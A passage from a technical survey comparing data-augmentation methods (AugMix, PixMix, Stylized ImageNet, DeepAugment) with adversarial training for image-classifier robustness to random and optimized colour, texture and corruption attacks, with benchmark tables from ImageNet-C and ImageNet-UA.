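where the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{M(c)}$ measures how far $p$ is from $M$ over all classes $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The Jensen-Shannon divergence JS is zero when the three answers agree. Suppose there are only two classes and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 and 0.3 on the altered versions. The average is 0.6, the three KL terms are 0.23, 0 and 0.18, and JS is about 0.14. The label $y$ enters only through the original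 picture. The altered versions affect training only by disagreeing with it or with each other.

This consistency loss still relies on random draws. In the arc example, two random hues would rarely include one that the model gets wrong, so its predictions for the altered versions would usually match its prediction for the original.

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how much each part of AugMix contributes, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Standard training gave an error of 26.9%. Applying one random chain per picture, without mixing, reduced it to 17.0%. Mixing reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2%, so the random chains alone account for more than half of the improvement.

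### PixMix and IPMix

AugMix mixes a picture only with altered copies of itself, so every colour in the result derives from the picture's own colours. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes in fractals and feature visualizations from outside. The 14,230 fractals, computer-drawn patterns that repeat at ever smaller scales, come from the art website DeviantArt. The 4,700 feature visualizations are pictures optimized to activate particular neurons of a network as strongly as possible. Both kinds are colourful and full of structure, but neither shows an object from any class, so the training picture can keep its label.

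PixMix starts with the original picture and, half the time, applies one ordinary operation such as rotate, solarize or posterize. It then picks a random number of mixing rounds from zero to four. In each round it takes either a picture from the collection or a freshly altered copy of the original and combines it with the current picture, by addition or by multiplication. In simplified form, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a current value $x$ and a value $z$ from the other picture become

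$$x'=a\,x+b\,z\qquad\text{or}\qquad x'=x^{a}\,z^{b}.$$

PixMix draws $a$ and $b$ at random and independently, so they need not add up to 1 as the weights in AugMix do.

Suppose PixMix mixes an orange pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) with a blue fractal pixel (0.1, 0.3, 0.9), using $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$. Addition gives (0.75, 0.45, 0.45), a dull red. Multiplication gives about (0.41, 0.31, 0.23), a dark brown. The next pixel may be mixed with a yellow part of the fractal and change differently, so the colour changes follow the fractal's pattern, and pixels that start with the same colour can end up with many different ones. A hue shift and ReColorAdv both change all pixels of the same colour in the same way. PixMix therefore produces a great variety of colours, but it would hardly ever recolour an image evenly, as these attacks do.

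Mixing training images with fractals and feature visualizations seems to help more than mixing them with altered copies of themselves. On CIFAR-100, a network with standard training had an average error of 50.0% on corrupted images. Mixing in only altered copies reduced this to 34.1%, mixing in only fractals and feature visualizations reduced it to 31.1%, and mixing in both reduced it to 30.5%.

*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) combines elements of AugMix and PixMix. Like AugMix, it runs several chains, averages them with random weights and blends the result with the original. Within a chain, it either applies an ordinary operation to the whole picture or mixes in a fractal, over the whole picture or only in a square or a long thin strip. It can mix the photograph and the fractal by addition, by multiplication or by taking each pixel at random from one of the two. It can also make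 this random choice separately for red, green and blue, so a pixel can take its red from the photograph and its blue from the fractal, which scatters new colours across the picture.

It is unclear whether IPMix's training overlapped with the benchmark. Huang and colleagues state that their operations do not overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, but they also give brightness as an example of an operation, and ImageNet-C contains a brightness corruption. If training included brightness changes, they could account for a little of the method's gain.

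### Style transfer and DeepAugment

The methods so far alter colours and add patterns, but a cat's fur usually still looks like fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed why that might be a weakness. They used style transfer to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with only 22.1% of a standard ResNet-50's.

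Their remedy was to make texture useless as a clue. For Stylized ImageNet they repainted every training picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The method, AdaIN, passes the photograph and the painting through a network that turns each into a stack of feature maps, each recording where some local pattern occurs. For each map it then replaces the photograph's average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ with those of the painting, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$:

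$$F'=\sigma_s\,\frac{F-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_s.$$

A second network turns the altered maps back into a picture. Only averages and spreads come from the painting, so its brushwork and palette carry over but its layout does not. The Natural Color Fool attack does much the same to the three colour channels, so it changes only colour.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether texture still revealed an image's class by using a network limited to patches of 9×9 pixels, which are too small to show most shapes. The correct class was among the network's top five guesses for 70.0% of images when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but for 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the stylized version. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the standard network under almost every distortion tested, including noise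 and contrast changes. The exception was blur, possibly because paintings are rich in fine detail. *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (Brochu, 2019) repeated the approach on four datasets and also found more shape bias and robustness, but no gain in accuracy.

Stylized ImageNet repaints each photograph in the style of one painting, and that style stays the same throughout training. The network sees a huge range of textures across the training set, but only one new texture on any given truck. A texture attack searches for a texture that makes the network fail on that particular truck.

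DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, distorts pictures by passing them through a deliberately damaged neural network. The network, which might normally compress or sharpen photographs, returns nearly the same picture when undamaged. DeepAugment sets some of its weights to zero, flips their signs or transposes them, and disturbs the signals passing between its layers in similar ways. The output still shows the same object, but with strange colours, smears and textures that nobody had to design by hand.

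According to the pseudocode in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), the program applies new damage to the weights for about one image in twenty and disturbs the signals differently for every image. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the whole training set through two such networks, saved both distorted copies and trained on them together with the originals. Each image's distortions stay fixed throughout training, as in Stylized ImageNet.

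### Gains on common corruptions

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test pictures at five levels of severity. For each corruption $c$, the benchmark adds up a network's error rates $E_{c,s}$ over the five severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. A network with an mCE of 80 makes roughly 80% as many errors as AlexNet. The AugMix, PixMix and IPMix papers all report mCE for ResNet-50.

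| mCE, lower is better | Standard training | AugMix | Stylized ImageNet | PixMix | IPMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix paper | 80.6 | 68.4 | 73.3 | – | – |
| PixMix paper | 78.2 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 65.8 | – |
| IPMix paper | 78.6 | 68.5 | – | 65.4 | 63.0 |

The Stylized ImageNet networks here trained on both original and stylized pictures. AugMix looks worse in the PixMix paper because Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues ran it without the consistency loss, which needs at least three times the memory. They also started from a trained network and continued for 90 epochs, whereas the networks in the AugMix paper trained from scratch for 180. Differences of two or three points between papers therefore mean little, but the ranking of methods within each paper is informative. Combining methods can improve results further. AugMix and Stylized ImageNet together reached 64.9 in the AugMix paper.

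Most of the 15 corruptions have little to do with colour. Three add noise, four blur the picture, and others warp, pixelate or compress it. Brightness and contrast change the colour values of the whole picture. Fog makes the whole picture paler, and snow and frost do so in places. No corruption shifts the hue, and only the four extra corruptions, which do not count towards the mCE, include a change in saturation.

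The PixMix paper lists the corruptions separately:

| Corruption error | Noise (average of three) | Fog | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79 | 69 | 62 | 75 |
| AugMix | 70 | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 65 | 66 | 62 | 69 |
| PixMix | 52 | 58 | 56 | 53 |

The three kinds of noise account for 44% of PixMix's total improvement, and fog, brightness and contrast together for 21%. Of these last three, brightness improves least under every method, and training on stylized pictures does not improve it at all, even though the paintings add new palettes. The AugMix paper also shows no gain on brightness from stylized training. AugMix's largest improvement in both papers is on contrast. Part of the reason may be that autocontrast and equalize also change a picture's contrast, so removing the operation named "contrast" did not fully separate training from testing.

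A low mCE is therefore good evidence of robustness to noise and bad weather, but it is almost no evidence of robustness to hue changes, since a network could halve its mCE and still misclassify every green truck.

ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues introduced along with DeepAugment, comes closer to testing unusual colours and textures. It contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. AugMix lowered the error to 58.9%, style transfer to 58.5%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and DeepAugment with AugMix to 53.2%. Adversarial training against small L-infinity changes raised the error to 68.6%. The random augmentations therefore also help with colours and textures chosen by artists, which are a harder and more varied test than a fixed list of filters, although the artists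 were not trying to fool the network.

Stylized ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had all lowered the error on ImageNet-C. *ImageNet-D* (2024) found that on pictures made by a diffusion model, models trained with them did about as well as those with standard training, or worse.

### Coloured overlays and random hue shifts

In *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) built ImageNet-CV to test the effect of colour itself. They took 50 pictures from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and laid 27 transparent colours over each one, which gives 1.35 million test pictures. The 27 colours are all the combinations of red, green and blue values of 0, 127 and 255.

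ResNet-50 scored 85.8% on the original pictures. Black, grey or white overlays lowered this to between 79% and 83%, while pure green lowered it to 51.7% and magenta to 49.3%. Black and white overlays also change brightness and reduce contrast, so the much larger drop under green and magenta must come mainly from the colour cast, a kind of change that ImageNet-C lacks.

Hu and Shi compared the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 with that of one trained with AugMix. The AugMix network was more accurate on the coloured pictures, including those with cyan and magenta overlays, where the ordinary one was weakest. So training without any hue or saturation operation can still give some robustness to colour casts. Equalize and autocontrast are plausible causes because both can create and remove such casts, but nobody has tested them one at a time on this dataset.

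The size of the benefit is less certain, because the gain appears only in a graph and a second table in the paper lists quite different results for ResNet-50, such as 72.0% instead of 82.7% under the black overlay. In both tables, saturated colours do far more damage than neutral ones. The 85.8% on original pictures is also suspiciously high for a network that usually scores 76% to 80% on pictures it has not seen, so some of the test pictures may come from its training set.

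Hu and Shi report accuracy for each colour separately but give no worst-case accuracy over the 27 overlays. The ordinary ResNet-50's worst-case accuracy is at most 49.3%, its accuracy for magenta.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested random colour changes on 36 newer and larger models. Each ImageNet test picture received one random alteration: a hue shift from anywhere on the colour wheel, a saturation or contrast factor between 0.1 and 1.9, or a similarly wide change of brightness. The table shows how often this made a model misclassify a picture it had classified correctly before.

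| Model | Training pictures | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 14.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Swin-L | 1.2 million | 7.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 400 million | 27.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 20.8% |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

Hue was the most damaging of the four changes for 27 of the 36 models. Saturation did little harm even at one tenth or nearly twice its normal level, which fits the composite attack's results. The best models make almost no mistakes under a single random hue shift. More training pictures do not guarantee this, since the CLIP model was trained on more than 300 times as many as ResNet-50 and failed almost twice as often. The comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation because the models differ in so many ways. DINOv2-G, for example, is very large and was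 trained on carefully selected pictures.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does isolate the effect of the training images. Zimmerli and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks for three more epochs with semi-transparent coloured polygons laid over half of the pictures. They then tested the networks with five-sided and twenty-sided polygons, which were not used in training, in familiar colours. Each network failed on fewer than 16% of the pictures, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for a network without this training. All three did worse when the polygons came in a new set of colours, but the two trained with two sets of colours declined less than the one trained with a single set.

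## The same distortions applied at random and optimized against the model

AugMix improves accuracy on ImageNet-C and on the coloured overlays of Hu and Shi, but neither test optimizes its distortions against the network. Measuring how much of the gain survives an attack requires random and optimized versions of the same distortion. Otherwise a low score under attack might only mean that the attack uses a harsher kind of distortion than the corruption benchmark does. Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA (UA for unforeseen adversaries) from distortions that come in both versions, and tested several networks trained with augmentation on it.

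### How ImageNet-UA works

Each distortion has its own parameters, which are bounded in size. The random version samples these parameters at random, while the optimized version uses up to 100 steps of PGD to choose them. The attacker has full access to the network. The developer may train the network in any way except on the benchmark's own attacks, so those attacks count as unforeseen.

The 2023 version has 19 distortions. Eight of them, the core attacks, count towards the main score, UA2, which is a network's average accuracy under the optimized versions:

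$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

Here $\varepsilon_A$ is the bound for attack $A$, set to the middle of three strengths. The table gives the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 under both the random and optimized versions of each distortion. For a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on L2 attacks, it gives accuracy under the optimized version only. The random results come from a sample of 1,000 pictures, of which the standard network gets 75.2% right without distortion.

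| Core attack | What the attacker adjusts | Standard, random | Standard, optimized | L2-trained, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Rings laid over the picture like wood grain | 55.7% | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | Shifts of the colour channels in horizontal bars of a greyed-out picture | 55.8% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| JPEG | The frequency values that JPEG compression stores | 74.3% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
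| Gabor | Patches of striped noise | 47.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope | Colours and borders of polygons laid over the picture | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | How strongly each block of the picture is pixelated | 74.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% |
| Elastic | The direction and distance in which each part is warped | 62.8% | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| Snow | The brightness of each snowflake | 74.8% | 0.1% | 15.4% |
| Average | | 56.4% | 1.6% | 13.9% |

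Random snow, pixelation and JPEG changes lower the standard network's accuracy by about a percentage point or less, while the optimized versions lower it to almost zero. Kaleidoscope is the exception, because the network already misclassifies almost every picture with random polygons, so optimizing them can lower accuracy only a little further.

UA2 measures robustness to odd distortions in general, since most of its attacks are not colour attacks. Glitch and Kaleidoscope change colours most visibly, but neither recolours an object the way a hue shift does.

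Two of the other eleven attacks come closer to colour and texture, but neither counts towards UA2. The HSV attack converts the picture to hue, saturation and value and runs PGD on those values, with a Gaussian filter to smooth the result. On ImageNet, the middle strength allows a change of 0.03. If hue runs from 0 to 1 in the code, that is about 11 degrees, far less than the 180 degrees Hosseini and Poovendran allow, but different parts of the picture can shift in different directions. The Texture attack finds the edges in a picture, draws them in black and whitens everything between them by an amount that the attacker sets for each pixel. Unlike tAdv, which adds a new texture, this attack removes texture, so a picture of a cat starts to look like a line drawing.

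People can still recognise most of the attacked pictures. In a multiple-choice test on 200 ImageNet classes, raters gave the right label to 95.4% of the unaltered pictures and 91.2% of the attacked ones. They did worst on Glitch, labelling 80.2% correctly and marking another 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. Every network in the benchmark scored far below these figures.

### The ranking reverses

Kaufmann and colleagues tested six ResNet-50 networks on the random distortions, ImageNet-C and the optimized attacks. One of the methods, Mixup, blends pairs of training images and their labels.

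| Training | Accuracy under random distortions | mCE (lower is better) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 76.7 | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 65.7 | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 61.1 | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 69.2 | 4.8% |
| L2 adversarial training | 43.2% | 89.0 | 13.9% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 40.6% | 85.1 | 10.0% |

Augmented networks rank highest and adversarially trained networks lowest when distortions are applied at random, both on ImageNet-C and with the benchmark's own distortions. The order reverses when an attacker optimizes the distortions against the model. AugMix gains 3.9 points in the random test and 1.9 under attack, while L2 adversarial training loses 12.0 points in the random test and gains 12.3 under attack.

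As in the arc example, random augmentation can lower the average loss by making failures rarer without eliminating them, and an attacker who follows the gradient will probably find one that remains. Adversarial training trains the model on exactly such failures. The training here used L2 changes, not snow or wood grain, but some of the benefit carries over to those distortions.

The L2-trained network scores poorly under random distortions mainly because it is less accurate to begin with, not because it is especially vulnerable to them. It classifies only 56.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Random distortions lower its accuracy by 13 points and the standard network's by 21, so it keeps a slightly larger share of its original accuracy (77% against 73%).

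Adversarially trained networks do, however, seem especially weak against changes in colour and brightness. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) put a coloured frame five pixels wide around ImageNet pictures, covering less than 9% of the area. Adversarially trained networks lost more than twice as much accuracy as ordinary ones, and the size of the drop depended more on the frame's colour. The PixMix paper by Hendrycks and colleagues measured how often a network changes its answer while a picture changes gradually, with a lower score being better. L-infinity adversarial training improved the average score from 58.0 to 38.5 but worsened the score for gradual brightening from 62 to 80. A brightness change moves every pixel in the same direction, often by far more than the 8 steps out of 255 that this network trained against.

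The augmentations also rank differently on the two kinds of test. DeepAugment has the best mCE of the three in the table and the worst UA2, while Mixup has the worst mCE and the best UA2. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another and mixes their labels to match, is a more extreme case. In the PixMix paper it barely changed the mCE (77.8, against 78.2 for standard training), but Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 6.1%, nearly twice that of AugMix. Most of that score comes from the Elastic and Wood attacks. Choosing an augmentation by its corruption score would therefore give the wrong one for these attacks, though the choice makes little difference when every UA2 is below 7%.

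Differences of a point or so should be treated with some caution anyway. Another table in the same paper gives 1.0% for standard training instead of 1.6%, and 1.8% for DeepAugment combined with AugMix, which is lower than either method scores alone. The attacks start from random points, but repeating them with five seeds changed the ResNet-50 score by only about 0.1 points, so something else must differ between the two tables.

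An accuracy of 13.9% is not much protection either. UA2 is an average over the eight attacks, so it overstates accuracy against an attacker who can choose any of them for each picture. Against that attacker, the L2-trained network's accuracy is at most 0.3%, which is its accuracy under Kaleidoscope alone.

### A thousand random tries

Kaufmann and colleagues tested how much of this damage depends on gradients by replacing PGD with a random search that tried 1,000 settings per picture. Accuracy was 74.1% under the random search and 7.2% under the gradient search.

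They don't name the network or the dataset, but it was probably a standard CIFAR-10 network with a UA2 of 7.4%, the nearest match in the paper, or a similar one. It can't be ResNet-50 on ImageNet, since a single random draw already reduces that network to 55%.

With hue, by contrast, the same number of random tries was enough for Hosseini and Poovendran to fool a CIFAR-10 network on nearly every picture. The difference is largely due to how many numbers the attacker must get right. Elastic warping has two numbers per pixel, or 2,048 for a 32×32 CIFAR-10 picture. As a rough model, suppose that each number can be $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ and shifts the loss up or down by the same small amount, which we can call one unit. Setting all $n$ numbers the right way raises the loss by $n$ units. Random settings mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is only $\sqrt n$ units, or about 45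 when $n$ is 2,048. The best of a thousand random settings raises the loss by a little over three times that, around 150 units out of a possible 2,048. With two numbers there are only four settings, and a handful of tries finds the best one.

Real distortions are more complicated than this model, but it explains why random search works so poorly for attacks with thousands of parameters. For the same reason, a network trained with one random warp per picture in each epoch will hardly ever encounter a warp in which most of the parameters combine to increase its error.

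Natural Color Fool, with its twelve numbers, falls in between, and it allows the same comparison of random and optimized distortions for a real colour attack. Yuan and colleagues ran it in stages against an undefended Inception-v3 network.

| Colours chosen by | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| Nobody (original picture) | 19.2% |
| One random draw | 27.3% |
| The worst of 50 random draws | 51.6% |
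| Ten rounds of random draws, each followed by gradient steps | 83.8% |

One random recolouring adds 8 percentage points of error, while the full attack adds 65. An attacker who simply picks the worst of 50 random recolourings can add about half as much error as the full attack. This network would be 73% accurate on a benchmark of randomly recoloured pictures, but it is only 16% accurate under the full attack.

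### Why the earlier version looks kinder to AugMix

An earlier version of ImageNet-UA has the same title but reports more favourable results for augmentation. In it, Kang, Sun and colleagues found that AugMix raised ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2, and they concluded that defences without adversarial examples were a promising direction.

| | Standard | Stylized ImageNet | AugMix | L2 adversarial training |
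|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version (mUAR) | 13.2 | 14.6 | 23.2 | 50.7 |
| 2023 version (UA2) | 1.6 | – | 3.5 | 13.9 |

The earlier scores are not accuracies. For each attack $A$, the benchmark adds up a network's accuracy at six distortion sizes and divides by a reference:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

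The reference ATA is the best accuracy that a ResNet-50 achieved at that size after adversarial training on the same attack. The overall score, mUAR, averages this over six attacks. Since the reference networks average between 59% and 75%, depending on the attack, the division inflates every score. Under the Gabor attack, for example, AugMix's score of 11.1 corresponds to an accuracy of 6.8%. Without the division, the improvement from 13.2 to 23.2 is an improvement in average accuracy from about 9% to about 16% across the six attacks.

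That is still well above 3.5%, and at least four other differences contribute:

- The six sizes start with distortions so small that an adversarially trained network hardly notices them, whereas UA2 uses one medium size.
- The earlier attacks were targeted. Each had to push the picture towards one wrong class chosen at random. A terrier that the attack must turn into a teapot may stay a terrier, even if turning it into another breed of dog would have been easy.
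- The earlier benchmark used every tenth ImageNet class, which removes many of those near neighbours. ResNet-50 gets 94.2% of the unaltered pictures right when it has only 100 classes to choose from.
- Only JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor count towards the main score in both versions. The earlier one completed its six with Fog, which the 2023 version keeps outside the core, and an L1 attack, which bounds the total of all the pixel changes.

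The L2 figure also needs a caveat because that network was trained on only the 100 classes, and its own baseline scored 14.0. The AugMix and Stylized ImageNet networks were trained on all 1,000 classes, and the testers ignored their other 900 outputs.

Still, both versions place AugMix above standard training and far below L2 adversarial training. AugMix achieves roughly a quarter of adversarial training's improvement in the earlier version and about 15% in the later one. Stylized ImageNet hardly changes the score in the earlier version, and its largest gains are about 3 points each under Gabor and L1.

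Among single attacks, AugMix helped most against L1, Elastic, Fog and Snow, by 13 to 14 points each, and not at all against JPEG. L2 adversarial training brought large gains against everything except Fog. Adversarial fog lays a broad, smooth veil over the picture, which makes it the closest of the six attacks to a change of colour or contrast. It is also the only one against which AugMix's random operations seem to give protection that training on small pixel changes does not.

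### AugMix and PixMix under PGD

The PixMix paper includes a more conventional test, a 20-step L-infinity PGD attack with a bound of 2/255, which is a quarter of the usual bound for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues report error rates, which the table converts to accuracies.

| Accuracy under PGD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| AutoAugment | 4.9% | 1.9% |
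| AugMix (without consistency loss) | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| PixMix | 17.9% | 7.1% |

PixMix doubles the accuracy of standard training but still misclassifies more than four in five pictures. On ImageNet, every method tested fell to zero accuracy under the same small bound. AutoAugment, which kept the colour, contrast and brightness operations that AugMix dropped, did worse than cropping and flipping alone.

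The collection of outside pictures matters more than the mixing. On CIFAR-100, mixing in only altered copies of the same photograph left accuracy at 3.3%, about the same as standard training. Using feature visualizations without fractals gave 8.5%. The best variant reached 9.4% by computing new feature visualizations from the network during training, so its augmentation depended on the model. These differences are between very low accuracies, though.

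On the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, PixMix reaches a UA2 of 15.0%, compared with 7.4% for a standard network of a different size. L-infinity adversarial training with a bound of 4/255 reaches 37.3%, and adding PixMix raises this further.

### Gains that a stronger attack may erase

Even these modest improvements could be partly an illusion, and a better search is needed to confirm them. DINOv2, the large network that made so few mistakes under random hue shifts, is a reason for caution. Its ViT-large version has the highest UA2 in the main ImageNet comparison, 27.7%, without adversarial training, and it also appeared to withstand some L-infinity attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the two refinements of PGD that form part of AutoAttack, one that adjusts its step size as it goes and one that targets several specific wrong classes in turn.

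| L-infinity bound | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, stronger attack | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, PGD | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 43.6% |
| 4/255 | 15.3% | 0.0% | 38.9% | 33.8% |
| 8/255 | 14.4% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 18.4% |

The stronger attack lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 3 to 6 points and DINOv2's to zero. The PGD column already hinted at this. Quadrupling the attacker's budget there halves the adversarially trained network's accuracy but lowers DINOv2's by barely two points, and such a small drop usually means that the attack got stuck.

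The core attacks behind UA2 also use plain PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% may be far too high. The gains of AugMix, Mixup and PixMix, none of which trained against an attack, may be far too high as well. Adversarially trained networks could also score lower under better attacks, but if the L-infinity results are a guide, the gap between the two kinds of training would widen. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend AutoAttack as a comparison for future work, but they did not rerun the core attacks with a stronger search.

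### Augmented networks against named colour attacks

This evidence is only a limited guide to how well random augmentation defends against an attacker who, for example, turns a truck green. The direct test would be to train a network with colour jitter, AugMix, PixMix or style transfer and attack it with ReColorAdv, ColorFool, Natural Color Fool or the HSV attack. There seem to be no published results for any of these sixteen combinations.

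In the attack papers, researchers tested defences other than random colour and style augmentation. Laidlaw and Feizi ran ReColorAdv on undefended and adversarially trained networks. Shamsabadi and colleagues tried ColorFool on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a special loss, both alone and combined with adversarial training. They also tried it on networks that first clean up the picture by reducing its number of colour levels, by median filtering or by JPEG compression. Yuan and colleagues tested eleven defences, none of which relies on random augmentation in training. Kaufmann and colleagues list the HSV attack but publish separate scores only for the core attacks.

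*Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compares networks trained with and without random mixing of the red, green and blue channels. Its attack also mixes the channels, using weights drawn at random rather than chosen to cause errors, so this is another average-case test.

Two studies come closest to a direct test, because each trained the model on the same family of changes that the attacker used. Hosseini and Poovendran trained on colour shifts, and their model kept 69.1% accuracy under a search through hue and saturation. Hsiung and colleagues tested a random version of composite training. AugMix, PixMix and style transfer do not provide this match between training and attack.

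Many of the published results on defences also come from transferred attacks, in which the attacker optimizes a picture against one network and shows it to another. Yuan and colleagues optimized all the pictures for their defence comparison against Inception-v3. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* optimized its cAdv pictures against ResNet-50, then tested them on the defended models. Such a test is realistic for an attacker without access to the target, but it provides little evidence about worst-case accuracy.

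In the transfer experiment in ImageNet-UA, distortions optimized against a different model were much closer in effect to random distortions than to distortions optimized against the tested model. ViT-small, whose design is quite different from ResNet-50's, gets 69.2% right under random core distortions. Its accuracy falls to 60.0% when the distortions are optimized against ResNet-50 and to 6.5% when they are optimized against ViT-small itself.

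Greyscale conversion similarly appeared to defend fairly well against a transferred colour attack but failed against a direct one. When Yuan and colleagues tested a greyscale network on transferred ReColorAdv images, errors rose from 26.7% to 34.4%. The greyscale CIFAR-10 network that Laidlaw and Feizi attacked directly kept almost none of its accuracy.

A defence that fails even against transferred pictures is seriously weak, however, and large colour changes do cause such failures. Natural Color Fool raised the error rate of an adversarially trained ResNeXt from 19.8% to 60.1% without querying it. ReColorAdv, which makes much smaller changes, raised it only to 24.3%. VGG-19 misclassified 57.7% of the Natural Color Fool pictures with no defence, and between 62.6% and 73.5% after they were cleaned up with JPEG compression or either of two learned filters. Yuan and colleagues suspect that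 the filters leave the false colours alone and damage useful detail such as feathers.

One can guess at some of the missing results. Laidlaw and Feizi found that robustness carries over to some extent between ReColorAdv and small additive changes. PixMix slightly improves accuracy under small additive changes, so it may also help a little against ReColorAdv, though the same doubt about stronger attacks applies. For the HSV attack, ordinary colour jitter covers the size of the hue changes, since it shifts hue by up to 36 degrees and the attack by only up to 11. It doesn't cover their pattern, because jitter turns every hue in the picture by the same angle, while the attack can turn one patch towards red and its neighbour towards green.

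cAdv may exploit a gap that all four augmentations leave open. Its authors noticed that it tends to paint blobs of colour that differ from their surroundings in hue but not in lightness. In ordinary photographs colour mostly changes at edges, where lightness changes too, so a classifier has probably seen few such blobs in training. A uniform hue shift does not create them where the original colour was even, and PixMix's fractals usually change lightness along with colour.

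The guess about the HSV attack would be the easiest of these to check, because the attack's code is public and the AugMix and DeepAugment networks have already been tested against the eight core attacks in the same framework.

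## When random augmentation covers the attacker's choices

Random augmentation is most likely to work when training draws from the same family of changes that the attacker searches, and when that family has few parameters. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour-shift training meets both conditions. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) tried the same idea with a larger family of colour changes and harder tasks.

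### Searching for the worst chain of operations

Volpi and Murino built image alterations from ten simple operations. Six of them (autocontrast, brightness, contrast, saturation, sharpness and solarize) come in 20 strengths each. Three others add a constant to the red, green or blue channel, in 30 strengths each, and the last converts the picture to greyscale, which makes 211 choices in total. Each alteration chains three or five of these choices, in any order and with repeats allowed, so there are 9.4 million chains of three and 418 billion of five. No operation rotates the hue, but adding to one channel gives the picture a colour cast.

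They searched in two ways for the chain of operations that lowers a model's accuracy most. Random search tries random chains and keeps the one that lowers accuracy most. Evolutionary search starts with ten random chains and uses them to make new ones. It favours chains that leave the model with low accuracy, cuts pairs of them at a random point and swaps the ends, then gives each operation a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. Both methods need only the model's predictions, not its gradients.

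The first target was a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. It classified the digits with 99.3% accuracy. The most harmful of 10,000 random chains of three cut this to 16.0%. Evolutionary search cut it to 12.2%, barely better than guessing among ten digits, although each run tried only 1,000 chains. The search typically needed about 310 chains to find one that was more harmful than 99.9% of random chains.

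MNIST is an easy target for such a search because the network was not trained on coloured digits. Solarize is also unusually destructive on MNIST because, with a threshold of 10, it turns the white strokes black, leaving only a grey outline of the digit on the black background.

### Training on random chains and on searched chains

Volpi and Murino then trained networks in three ways. For random augmentation, they applied a randomly drawn chain to each training picture. The other two methods build a list of harmful chains, starting with only "no change". After the network has trained for a while on chains drawn from the list, a short search, random in one method and evolutionary in the other, finds a chain that the current network handles badly and adds it to the list. On MNIST, they repeated this 100 times.

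The table shows the trained networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures and under the worst chain that evolutionary search found for them. In CamVid, a set of street scenes, the model has to label every pixel, so accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly.

| | Standard training | Random chains | Chains from random search | Chains from evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
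| MNIST, worst chain found | 12.2% | 92.7% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
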